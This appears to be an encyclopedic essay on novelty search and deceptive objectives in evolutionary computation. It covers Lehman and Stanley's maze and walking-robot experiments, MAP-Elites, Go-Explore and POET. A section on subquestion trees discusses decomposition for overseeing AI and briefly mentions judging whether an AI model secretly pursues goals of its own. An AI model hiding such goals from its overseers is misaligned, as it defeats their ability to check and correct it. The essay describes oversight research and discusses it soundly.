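# Deceptive objectives, stepping stones and novelty search in open-ended discovery

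## Background: goals that mislead search, and questions broken into subquestions

Novelty search is a computer search method that keeps candidate solutions that behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they come to a goal. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). They argued that pursuing a stated goal can lead a search astray, because the steps that lead to a discovery often do not resemble it. They first applied this argument to evolutionary computation, in which programs breed solutions by variation and selection, and later extended it to schooling, research funding and invention. If they are right, the argument also bears on a common way of organising inquiry, in which people or AI systems break a large question into smaller ones and pursue only those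 that should help answer it.

### Search as a loop

A search program runs in a loop. It proposes candidates, such as antenna designs or control programs for a walking robot, scores each one, keeps the best scorers, and alters those to make the next round of candidates. Discarded candidates leave no descendants, so the scoring rule determines which designs the program can still reach in later rounds, as well as which one it picks at the end.

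The usual scoring rule is an objective, a measure of closeness to a stated goal, known in evolutionary computation as the fitness function. In everyday English, an objective is the goal itself, and Lehman and Stanley use the word both ways. The difference matters because a goal can be sensible while the measure of closeness to it is a bad guide.

In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman compare following an objective to the children's game of hot and cold, in which one child looks for a hidden treasure while the others call "hotter" or "colder". The game works in an open room, where every step towards the treasure also shortens the route to it. If a wall with a door at its far end stands between the child and the treasure, a child who obeys the calls will get stuck at the wall. That spot is a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than anything a small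 change could turn it into but still falls short of the goal.

Lehman and Stanley give an example from robotics in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). Early in a search for a two-legged robot that walks, every candidate falls over. If the objective rewards distance, the robot that falls farthest scores best, and a program that keeps refining that fall will probably never produce a step.

### The finger trap

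Lehman and Stanley illustrate the problem with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube with a finger stuck in each end. Pulling the fingers apart stretches the tube, which narrows and grips them harder. Suppose a program looks for a way out and scores each move by how far apart the fingers are. Pulling raises the score only slightly, however hard the pull. Pushing the fingers together scores worse than doing nothing, so the program discards it. But the fingers can slide free only after pushing has widened the tube.

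An objective of this kind is deceptive, meaning that improving the score leads the search away from the goal. The word doesn't imply that anyone meant to fool the program, and the measure would look reasonable to most people who had never seen a finger trap. Pushing inwards is a stepping stone, an intermediate result from which a search can reach a later discovery, whether or not it resembles that discovery.

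In the trap, "closeness" has two meanings. The score measures distance in centimetres, but the search depends on how many moves remain. Pushing inwards increases the distance while reducing the number of remaining moves by one. Jones and Forrest, whose 1995 work Lehman and Stanley discuss, proposed rating a problem's difficulty by how well the score tracks the real distance to the goal, which is probably the clearest way to think about deception. It also distinguishes a misleading score from an uninformative one. The 2008 paper gives an example of an uninformative score. A simulated two-legged robot is hard to train without first hanging it from a string, because it falls over on every attempt, which hides any improvement in how its legs swing.

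Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* adopts a working definition of a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in a reasonable time. This is looser than David Goldberg's original 1987 definition, which concerned small genetic building blocks that fail to combine into the best solution. The looser definition is easy to apply, but failure alone does not establish that the objective was responsible. A search can also run out of time because of a clumsy encoding, badly chosen settings or too little computation, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that such choices affect performance. Showing that the objective was responsible requires changing the scoring rule, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the search does better.

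Researchers knew about the problem long before 2008, and a common remedy was to lead the search through a series of graded tasks, each with its own objective. This works if somebody already knows the stepping stones, but for an ambitious goal usually nobody does. Lehman and Stanley proposed using novelty as a substitute for that knowledge. Their program rewards any behaviour unlike those it has already produced, because any new behaviour might be a stepping stone, and it uses the goal only to check whether a candidate has met it. They first tried this on simulated robots in mazes with misleading dead ends, and they warned in their 2011 paper that the method was "no silver bullet".

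### From an algorithm to a claim about achievement

The 2008 paper appeared at a conference on artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated worlds in the hope of reproducing the way natural evolution endlessly produces new forms. Evolution does this without working toward a final organism. Lehman and Stanley based their argument partly on engineering and partly on a view from biology, which they themselves called controversial, that natural selection is not the main driver of complexity and can even hold it back.

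Lehman and Stanley made a bolder version of this claim in a 2011 book chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They hypothesized that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". They cited John Stuart Mill, who had called it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon resemble the phenomenon. For example, humans descend from something like a flatworm, but a breeder who wanted human intelligence and scored worms by their intelligence would have had no reason to keep that ancestor.

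By 2015 the hypothesis had become a book for general readers, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. In the preface, Stanley writes that an idea about algorithms unexpectedly turned into one about culture, science and personal life, and he credits Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images, with the initial inspiration. The book's examples come largely from the history of technology. Early computers ran on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes, and the Wright brothers needed an engine, which had not been invented for aeroplanes. FoAM's reading notes on the book quote Stanley and Lehman's generalisation: "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind."

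These writings contain two claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weak claim is that some objectives are deceptive, so keeping varied stepping stones can help a search reach its goal. The strong claim is that, in general, people and systems make ambitious discoveries only or mostly when they are not aiming for them. Stanley made the strong claim himself when the book came out, telling the University of Central Florida that our greatest achievements do not result from having set them as the original objective.

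The weak claim is an existence claim, so a few good cases can support it. A good case would be a search that stalls when guided by closeness to the goal but succeeds, on the same budget, when it keeps variety. Evidence against the claim would have to show that such cases have another explanation. A slightly better objective might have done just as well, or random search might have, in which case the success wasn't due to novelty. Even if the weak claim holds, it doesn't establish how often deception occurs in problems that people care about.

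The strong claim is about a proportion, and anecdotes are poor evidence for proportions. A list of lucky accidents leaves out the accidents that led nowhere and the discoveries people made by persistently pursuing a goal. Testing the claim requires a sample of ambitious discoveries, chosen without regard to how they were made, and some record of what the discoverers were trying to do. Judging whether it helps to aim at a discovery also requires counting failures. If a thousand people aim at a cure and one succeeds, while a million people aim at other things and one finds a cure by accident, each group has produced one cure, but the first group's success rate was a thousand times higher.

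The vacuum tube is good evidence that people with other aims developed a *prerequisite* of the computer, but it doesn't show much about the aims of the people who built the first computers. They were trying to build a computer, just as the Wright brothers were trying to fly. In the extracts that FoAM collected, Stanley and Lehman accept that setting an objective makes sense when the goal is one stepping stone away. But then the history of a typical invention has an undirected part and a directed part, and a critic can fairly ask why the undirected part should get most of the credit.

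Stanley and Lehman direct their argument at ambitious goals, whose achievement is "anything but certain", such as a cure for cancer. They exempt modest objectives, such as a manufacturer's plan to raise efficiency by 5 percent. The Moon landing looks like an obvious counterexample. kingcnut (2026) defends the book in *Review Essay*, replying that NASA faced real unknowns but could break many of the steps down into engineering problems, which nobody could have done in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. That reply is reasonable, but if every planned success is judged afterwards to have been within reach, and therefore not really ambitious, no planned success can count against the strong claim. The claim is testable only if people judge how ambitious a goal is before anyone knows the outcome.

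History alone is unlikely to settle the matter. *The structure of invention*, an essay on how new technologies arise, reports that the process varies so much that universal patterns seem not to exist. Some inventions come from huge programmes and others from low-budget private efforts. Historical and funding records describe real cases but rarely allow controlled comparisons. Simulations make such comparisons possible but provide little evidence of how common deception is in the world, so the two claims need several kinds of evidence.

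### Subquestion trees

Much organised inquiry runs in the opposite direction from novelty search. It starts with the goal and works backwards. A subquestion tree is a question broken into smaller questions, each asked because its answer should help with the one above. A textbook by CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, uses the question of how to invest $100,000 to achieve the most social good. It might split like this:

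- How should someone invest $100,000 to do the most social good?
  - 1. Which problems could extra money still reduce cheaply?
    - 1.1. What does it cost to prevent one death from malaria?
    - 1.2. How much of that work lacks funding?
  - 2. Which organisations could put the money to use?
    - 2.1. What did they achieve with their last grants?

Answers travel upwards. Whoever has 1.1 and 1.2 can attempt 1, and whoever has 1 and 2 can attempt the question at the top.

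AI researchers used this structure to supervise systems on work too hard for a person to judge as a whole. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building a training signal for difficult problems out of solutions to easier ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes how this works for a hard question *Q*. Existing systems answer a set of simpler questions *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, and a person combines their answers into a best guess at the answer to *Q*. That guess becomes the target for training a stronger system to answer *Q* directly. The stronger system can help with the simpler questions in the next round, and the process repeats. Training can also teach systems to find good subquestions and to combine the answers.

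Breaking a question into subquestions appeals to overseers because small steps are easier to check than large ones. The research organisation Ought calls this approach factored cognition, and its *Factored Cognition* describes it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The alternative is to train a system end to end and supervise only its final results, which is little help when the result is a forecast for 2050 or a theory that nobody can yet test. With a tree of subquestions, an overseer can check the intermediate steps. *Thoughts on process based supervision* imagines an AI that prints out step 1, then step 1.1, then step 1.1.1, while people audit a random printout, decide how much they like it, and train the AI on that judgment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls decomposition a core strategy for overseeing AI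 at scale, although *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully split.

The worry comes from Lehman and Stanley's argument. Every question in the tree is there because of its bearing on the goal. A person or program applies a relevance filter, a rule or judgement that drops any subquestion that does not seem to serve the question above it. This is the same search loop, with questions as the candidates and apparent relevance as the score. kingcnut points out that a person trying to imagine a computer in 1900 would have had no obvious reason to work on high-frequency alternating current in radio receivers, the problem that vacuum tubes first addressed. A tree rooted in "How can we build a calculating machine?" would very likely have left that problem out.

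The parallel is not exact, though, because relevance is a judgement about what would help, and a helpful step need not resemble the goal or raise any score. Someone stuck in a finger trap could ask how it grips their fingers, discover that the weave tightens under tension, and deliberately push inwards. The tree goes wrong only where someone misjudges relevance, which is most likely when the useful connection depends on something nobody has discovered yet.

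Breaking that judgement into subquestions also does not reliably make it easier. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how people might assess whether a new AI model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. One subquestion is how relevant a given experiment is to the verdict, and they expect human experts to keep disagreeing about some subquestions of this sort. They argue that splitting the task still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far that holds for the research they have in mind.

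## Mazes and walking robots: the first novelty search experiments

In 2008 Lehman and Stanley ran the same search several times on simulated robots in mazes, changing only the scoring rule. In 2011 they added tests of where novelty search fails and a second task in which a robot learns to walk.

### The algorithm

A designer can make almost any evolutionary program run novelty search by replacing its objective with a measure of how unusual a candidate is. That measure depends on a behaviour characterisation, a list of numbers the designer picks to describe what a candidate does. For the mazes, Lehman and Stanley picked the two coordinates of the robot's position when its time runs out, so two robots that end at the same spot by different routes count as behaving alike.

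The program repeats these steps:

1. Run a new candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Find the *k* nearest behaviours, looking both in the current population and in the archive, a permanent store of earlier candidates that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. Take the mean distance to those *k* neighbours. This is the sparseness of the area around the candidate, and it serves as the novelty score.
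4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Stop if the candidate has reached the goal. Otherwise, breed new candidates from the highest scorers and start again.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours and dist measures the difference in behaviour between two candidates.

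Suppose *k* is 3 and a robot stops 3, 4 and 5 units away from its three nearest neighbours. The 2011 version averages the squared distances (9, 16 and 25), so the robot scores about 16.7. The archive threshold starts at 6.0, so this robot would go into the archive. A robot that stops one unit from each of its three nearest neighbours scores 1, so it stays out of the archive and will probably leave no offspring. The actual experiments used a *k* of 15.

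The threshold changes during the search to keep the archive growing at a steady pace. In the 2008 version, the program lowered it by 5 percent whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and raised it by 20 percent if more than four candidates had entered in that time. An evaluation is one trial of one candidate, the usual unit for measuring how much computation such a search takes. The score for any given spot also falls as more robots stop near it, so novelty is not a fixed objective and may not count as an objective at all.

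Novelty search could never try every possible control program, because there are endlessly many. Lehman and Stanley argue that it can still reach a goal because a huge number of different programs leave the robot in the same place, so there are far fewer behaviours than programs. The early robots mostly run into walls. Once the search has collected a few ways of doing that, a robot can score well only by avoiding the walls and getting somewhere new. Lehman and Stanley also give some credit to NEAT, the breeding method they used, which starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. They argue that this makes the search work through simple behaviours before complicated ones.

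### Two mazes

Each robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicate the direction of the goal. A neural network converts the readings into steering and speed. The robot has 400 time steps, and finishing within five units of the goal counts as a solution. The robot has no map, and the program searches for a network that can steer through the maze using the sensors rather than planning a route.

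Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with the same settings under three scoring rules. The first was fitness, a constant minus the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal. The second was novelty, which compared the robot's final position with those of other robots. The third gave every robot a random score, to check that novelty search wasn't merely random search.

The medium maze has dead ends that bring a robot close to the goal. In the hard maze, a search must pass through areas with much lower fitness before it can find a way round. Each scoring rule had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

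Fitness-based search and novelty search both solved the medium maze in every run, but novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness-based search took 56,334. Random selection solved it in 21 runs. On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, fitness-based search in 3 and random selection in 4.

On the hard maze, selecting robots by how close they had come to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. A general lack of variety doesn't easily explain this, because NEAT already protects variety by having networks compete mainly within their own species. But it groups networks into species by their structure, and robots whose networks have different structures can all drive into the same dead end.

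Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) later obtained very similar results in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, running both mazes 100 times with a limit of 75,000 evaluations. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 93 runs, and on the medium maze it averaged 19,814 evaluations, compared with 48,186 for fitness-based search. On two new mazes with longer routes and more dead ends, novelty search succeeded in 85 and 48 of 100 runs, while fitness-based search never solved either.

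These results count against one particular objective, straight-line distance, which ignores walls. Anyone with a map could write a better objective that measures the distance left to travel along the corridors and so stops rewarding dead ends. The usual reply is that the maze stands for problems where nobody has a map. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the maze as a metaphor for search, with walls as barriers and dead ends as local optima, and notes that both mazes are deceptive by design. That seems a fair use of a maze, though it means the experimenters created the deception themselves.

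### Taking away walls and changing the description

Lehman and Stanley also looked for conditions under which novelty search would fail, and found one by removing two outer walls of the hard maze, which let robots wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. In the closed maze, robots could keep reaching new places only by learning to avoid walls. With the walls removed, a robot outside the maze could reach a new place by veering slightly to one side of an earlier robot's path, without learning anything about corridors.

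Lehman and Stanley then put the walls back and changed the behaviour characterisation. They recorded the robot's position 200 times during each trial, which gives 400 numbers instead of two. They found no significant loss of performance, even though the number of possible behaviours grows exponentially with the number of values recorded.

Coarser descriptions of behaviour also slowed the search surprisingly little. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, and only the two coarsest made much difference. The worst was the four-by-four grid, which distinguishes just 16 behaviours. The program still solved the maze with it, but needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the original figure.

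Novelty search did worse when a robot was described only by its fitness, solving 11 of 40 runs. Under this description, all robots that finish at the same distance from the goal are identical, wherever they are. A robot stuck behind a wall 30 units from the goal can therefore keep a robot in an open corridor, also 30 units from the goal, from counting as novel, and the program may drop the second robot even though it was making progress. This version still did better than rewarding fitness directly, for which Lehman and Stanley report 4 successes in this comparison and 3 in their main results.

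### A robot that learns to walk

Mazes might simply suit novelty search, so Lehman and Stanley also tested it on a task that other researchers already considered difficult. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and the trial ended early if it fell. Its neural network received only one signal from each foot, showing whether that foot was touching the ground.

Fitness was the square of the distance between the robot's starting and final positions. For novelty search, the behaviour characterisation recorded how far and in which direction the robot's centre of mass had moved at each second of the trial. A robot that toppled in an unusual way could therefore score as well as one that walked.

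Across 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8. The difference in averages is significant but fairly modest, and the results from novelty search varied much more from run to run. Novelty search found a rhythmic stride in 80 percent of its runs, while more than 40 percent of the fitness runs got stuck at a local optimum, with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

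Two features of this experiment make it harder to interpret than the mazes. First, novelty search used a second-by-second record, while fitness used only the start and end points. Lehman and Stanley argue, correctly, that adding the record to the fitness score would have favoured a particular style of walking, but the two methods were still scored on different information. Second, the robot walked on open ground, where the unvisited areas lay further from the start, which is where the experimenters wanted it to go. In the maze without outer walls, by contrast, novelty search got lost in empty space away from the goal. Rewarding novelty in the walking task probably often rewarded distance too, so the result is weaker evidence than the hard maze for the value of ignoring a goal.

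### Which descriptions help

Lehman and Stanley concluded that treating different behaviours as identical does harm when it hides stepping stones, but they didn't define a stepping stone precisely enough to predict when that would happen. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) proposed a measure that predicts this.

Their idea is to look at what a candidate's descendants are likely to achieve. Take a candidate, mutate it at random for *K* generations, and note the fitness of what comes out. Considering every way the mutations could go gives a probability for each level of fitness, which Kistemaker and Whiteson call the candidate's descendant fitness probability. Written out, the probability that candidate *x* has a descendant of fitness *f* after *K* generations is

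*D*(*x*, *f*, *K*) is the sum, over every candidate *y* with fitness *f*, of the probability that *x* turns into *y* in *K* mutations.

Two candidates with equal current fitness can have very different prospects on this measure, and an objective is deceptive when it favours candidates whose prospects are poor. A good behaviour characterisation treats candidates with the same prospects as alike, so the program doesn't waste time exploring both, and separates candidates whose prospects differ a lot. For candidates whose prospects are similar but not identical, Kistemaker and Whiteson predicted that merging them would save effort only if the program had previously treated their behaviours as very different. If their behaviours were already close together, the program was putting little effort into exploring both.

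They tested this on a task simple enough to calculate. Each candidate consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, all starting in one corner. Only the first point mattered, and it had to reach the opposite corner. When the behaviour characterisation included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million evaluations, because the program kept collecting new arrangements of the three irrelevant points. When it included only the first point, the search took an average of 63,440 evaluations.

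The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so a point at (10, 40) offers the same chance of reaching the goal as one at (40, 10). Kistemaker and Whiteson folded the grid along that diagonal, so that the program treated mirror images as one behaviour, and the number of evaluations needed fell to 27,427. They then folded it along the other diagonal instead. This left the same number of distinct behaviours but put the goal on top of the start. A candidate that had reached the goal now looked the same as one that had never moved, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

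The same approach helps explain the results on coarse grids. Kistemaker and Whiteson found that merging neighbouring squares into larger cells never helped, and that it hurt once the cells were larger than a single mutation could cross. All the candidates inside such a cell look alike, so the search there is random until a mutation happens to leave the cell. A similar effect probably slowed Lehman and Stanley's program on the four-by-four grid.

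Kistemaker and Whiteson also had a different explanation for why the 400-number description did no harm. Lehman and Stanley had attributed this to NEAT starting with small networks. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared the robot's final position alone with a record of eight positions along the way. In the hard maze, the earlier positions correlated strongly with the final one, so the longer description added little information and the two performed about equally. In the medium maze, the correlation was weaker and the final position alone worked better, as they had predicted.

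The results from a third maze, shaped like a star, did not match the researchers' expectations. The correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, yet using the final position alone made the search much less efficient. They suspected that robots got stuck in the star's narrow corridors, where robots with very different prospects end up in nearly the same place, but they did not settle the question.

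The theory also gives little direct help to someone designing a search. Calculating descendant fitness probabilities on a real problem requires knowing the fitness of every possible candidate, and anyone who knew that would already have the solution. In practice, the designer has to guess which features matter. This is still easier than writing a good objective. In the maze experiment, the designer needed to know only that position matters, not which positions lead to the goal. But Kistemaker and Whiteson thought that finding a good behaviour characterisation might in general be as hard as solving the original problem, and they found it ironic that a method meant to ignore fitness depends on knowing what affects it.

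### Variants, and mazes that nobody designed to deceive

Most researchers who took up novelty search copied Lehman and Stanley's settings. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, checked whether those settings mattered. They used six mazes, including one with no deceptive dead ends and one with no outer boundary, and ran each variant 30 times in each maze.

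No other number of neighbours tested, from 1 to 199, did significantly better than 15 with any kind of archive. Filling the archive with randomly chosen candidates worked better than filling it with the most novel ones, and having no archive worked about as well as the best alternatives, provided that *k*, the number of neighbours, was small. One argument for random filling is that an archive full of unusual candidates makes the program less likely to return to areas that deserve another look.

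Gravina and colleagues found similar evidence with surprise search, which rewards a robot for stopping far from where recent trends would have predicted, even if earlier robots had already been there. On their two hardest mazes, it succeeded in 99 and 67 runs out of 100, more than novelty search did on either. They suggest that the freedom to revisit places may be the reason, though they had not tested this. Whatever the reason, strict novelty doesn't seem to be the only or the best way to solve a deceptive maze.

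Gomes and colleagues also replaced NEAT with a simpler evolutionary algorithm whose networks have a fixed size. Once tuned, it performed as well as NEAT. This result is evidence against the idea that novelty search needs networks that grow from simple to complex.

Their strongest evidence against abandoning objectives altogether is that the variants that succeeded most often rewarded both novelty and fitness, either by adding the two scores with equal weight or by treating them as separate aims. Both approaches beat novelty alone by a significant margin. So even across a set of mostly deceptive mazes, distance to the goal was still useful, as long as it wasn't the only thing the program rewarded. Quality diversity methods, which keep the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour, also combine novelty and fitness.

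Results on larger problems are mixed. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Cuccu and Gomez (2011) objected that earlier studies had used problems with a limited number of possible "different" solutions. On a task with far more, they found that selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over selecting for fitness. Work on robot swarms was more encouraging. Gomes (2013) found that novelty search needed only simple summaries of each whole simulation to find good solutions to a resource-sharing task, but also warned that the method can spend much of its effort on new behaviour that is useless.

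Gravina and colleagues came closest to testing how often deception arises when nobody has planned it. They had a program generate 60 mazes by repeatedly dividing a square with walls, each with a gap at a random place, and ran each method 50 times per maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than fitness-based search in 40 percent of the mazes and less often in 15 percent, and the two tied in the rest. On average, novelty search needed only about a tenth less computation to reach the goal, whereas in the hand-made medium maze it had needed less than half as much as fitness-based search. Even this sample isn't neutral, because the researchers set the number of walls to avoid mazes that every method would solve quickly. Novelty search also struggled in the same mazes as fitness-based search, so it did not help with every kind of difficulty.

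Mazes have remained the standard test. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses deceptive maze navigation as a representative benchmark and defines behaviour as the robot's final position. Gomes and colleagues report that findings from mazes have generally held in more realistic robot tasks, but much of the controlled evidence comes from small simulated worlds whose designers already knew that position was the right thing to measure. In those worlds, objectives are sometimes deceptive, and a search that rewards new behaviour can often escape the resulting dead ends.

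## Keeping the goal while preserving variety

The maze experiments showed two weaknesses in pure novelty search. It can waste effort on behaviour that is new but useless, as when robots wandered out through the missing walls, and it does nothing to improve a good candidate once it has found one. From 2010 on, researchers brought the goal back into the search in several ways, while trying to keep the variety that had led robots out of dead ends.

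### A minimum standard

The smallest change is to keep rewarding novelty but let a candidate reproduce only if it meets a basic standard chosen for the task. Lehman and Stanley proposed this method in 2010 and called it minimal criteria novelty search. For instance, requiring robots to finish inside a maze would stop the search from exploring the empty space outside it. In two maze experiments, the method found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or fitness-based search.

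*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) lists the drawbacks. The designer must know the task well enough to choose the standard. If no early candidate meets it, the search is effectively random, so someone may have to breed a suitable starting candidate first. If the standard is too strict, most mutated candidates fail it and the program wastes its evaluations. A later version starts with a lenient fitness requirement and tightens it during the search. However, Jundt and Helmuth (2019) note in *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* that this version did poorly on deceptive problems where simpler mixtures of novelty and fitness did well.

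### MAP-Elites: a champion for every kind of behaviour

A minimum standard still does not favour a fast robot over a slow one if both meet it. Rewarding speed across the whole population brings back the old problem, because the fastest kind of robot crowds out the others. Lehman and Stanley compared this to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers. In 2011, they proposed rewarding novelty but comparing each candidate's performance only with that of the candidates that behave most like it. This was one of the first quality diversity methods.

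The best known of these methods is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The designer chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features to vary, such as its height and weight. The program then works as follows:

1. Divide the features into ranges, which gives a grid of cells.
2. Create some random candidates, measure them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two land in the same cell, keep the better performer.
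3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
4. Measure the copy and find the cell it belongs in.
5. If that cell is empty, or the copy outperforms the occupant, put the copy there. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the computing budget runs out.

Suppose a nine-cell grid starts with three robots, whose speeds are 3, 4 and 9 metres per minute. The table shows how the grid might change over four rounds.

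| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | empty | empty, then 2 | 3 |
| Medium height | empty | 4, then 6 | empty |
| Short | 9, then 11 | empty | empty |

In round one, the program picks the tall, heavy robot and produces a lighter copy with a speed of 2. This is the slowest robot so far, but its cell is empty, so it stays. In round two, the program copies the short, light robot and gets another short, light one with a speed of 7, which it discards. In round three, a copy of the slowest robot is shorter and reaches a speed of 6, replacing a robot with a speed of 4. In round four, a copy of the robot with a speed of 6 is short and light and reaches 11, replacing the previous champion. The fastest robot in the grid therefore descends from the slowest. A program that bred only from the fastest robot would never have copied the slowest one.

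Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to report whether a pattern appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and by how modular they were. In 20 runs per method with equal numbers of evaluations, MAP-Elites beat random sampling, Lehman and Stanley's method of local competition, and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It even found better single networks than the evolutionary algorithm, which selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune called the data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

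Mouret and Clune also found that most champions had parents from nearby cells, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen champions passed through many regions of the grid. The advantage could still have come just from giving the program many targets instead of one. They cite a direct test by Nguyen and colleagues in 2015, who ran a separate search for each cell and got worse candidates than MAP-Elites found for the same cells. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting a candidate bred for one cell compete for another.

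### Go-Explore: returning to a promising place

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a video game. Some games give points so rarely that a program may never earn any. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier methods struggled with such games because the program lost what it had learned about reaching promising places, and because it kept making random moves on the way back, which often stopped it from arriving.

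The Go-Explore method keeps an archive of places it has reached in the game. It shrinks each screen image to a coarse greyscale version and treats similar-looking images as one cell. For each cell, it saves the game state and the best sequence of moves that led there. It then picks a cell, favouring promising ones, and returns to it by restoring the saved state. From there it makes 100 mostly random moves, adding any new cells to the archive and replacing an old entry when it finds a higher-scoring or shorter way to the same cell. A second stage trains a neural network on the best sequences, so that it can play even when the game sometimes repeats the network's previous move.

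Ecoffet and colleagues trained such networks for eleven Atari games that were either notoriously hard to explore or that earlier programs had not yet solved. Go-Explore beat the average human score in all eleven. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier program and 4,753 for the average human. On *Pitfall*, where no earlier program had scored any points under the same test conditions, it averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average of 6,463.

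The scores were much higher when the researchers defined the cells by features they knew to matter, such as the player's room and position. Go-Explore then averaged 1,731,645 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, above the human world record of 1.2 million, and 102,571 on *Pitfall*, where the maximum is 112,000. As with novelty search, a good description of what counts as different greatly improved the results.

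Most earlier programs didn't have the advantage of reloading a saved game, so the researchers also built a version that has to play its way back to each stored place. Using the same hand-chosen features, this version averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall*, so reloading explains only part of the success.

A test with a simulated robot arm helps show what the archive contributes. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it received a reward only for succeeding. The researchers compared Go-Explore with a program that earned a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells, using the same description of the cells. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore, that program had never placed the object on the shelf and had found only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore found. Both programs favoured unfamiliar cells,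 but only Go-Explore could return to a stored place before exploring further. Like MAP-Elites, Go-Explore also used the score, both to choose between routes to the same cell and to train the final player.

### POET: inventing the problems as well

In all of these methods, a person supplies the problem. Brant and Stanley had already relaxed this in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) by evolving mazes together with the robots that solve them. A maze can reproduce only if at least one robot solves it, and a robot can reproduce only if it solves at least one maze. This produced varied mazes and successful robots without any archive or behaviour characterisation, but once a robot could solve a maze, selection did not favour getting better at it.

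Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, added that pressure to improve. Their program, POET, maintains up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and repeatedly does three things:

- It makes new courses by altering ones whose walkers are doing well. It discards any that look too easy or too hard, and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
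- It trains each walker on its own course, using a method that tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the network towards those that score well.
- It tests walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if a visitor does better.

In one run of POET, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this walker back to the flat course, where it improved further and reached a score of 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training and showed no sign of standing up. Someone trying only to improve walking on flat ground would have had no reason to train the walker on stumps.

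Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had generated and solved, and tried to solve them more directly. They began by training new walkers from scratch on five of the courses, with five attempts at each. A walker needed 230 points to succeed. The best attempts scored 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on steep steps and 19.2 on a mixed course. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling over.

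A fairer comparison is with a curriculum, a series of courses that starts on flat ground and gets gradually harder until it matches the target. The researchers gave this method five attempts at each target. It often succeeded on the easiest targets, which exceeded a set threshold for only one of stump height, gap width and roughness, but it failed on those that exceeded two or all three.

This comparison favours POET in two ways. First, the targets were all courses that POET had already solved, and nobody checked whether it could reach a course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee this. Second, the curriculum received only as much training as POET had spent on the chain of courses and transfers leading to the target. Someone using POET to solve one particular course would also have to run all the branches that led elsewhere. Each full run took about ten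 days on 256 processor cores.

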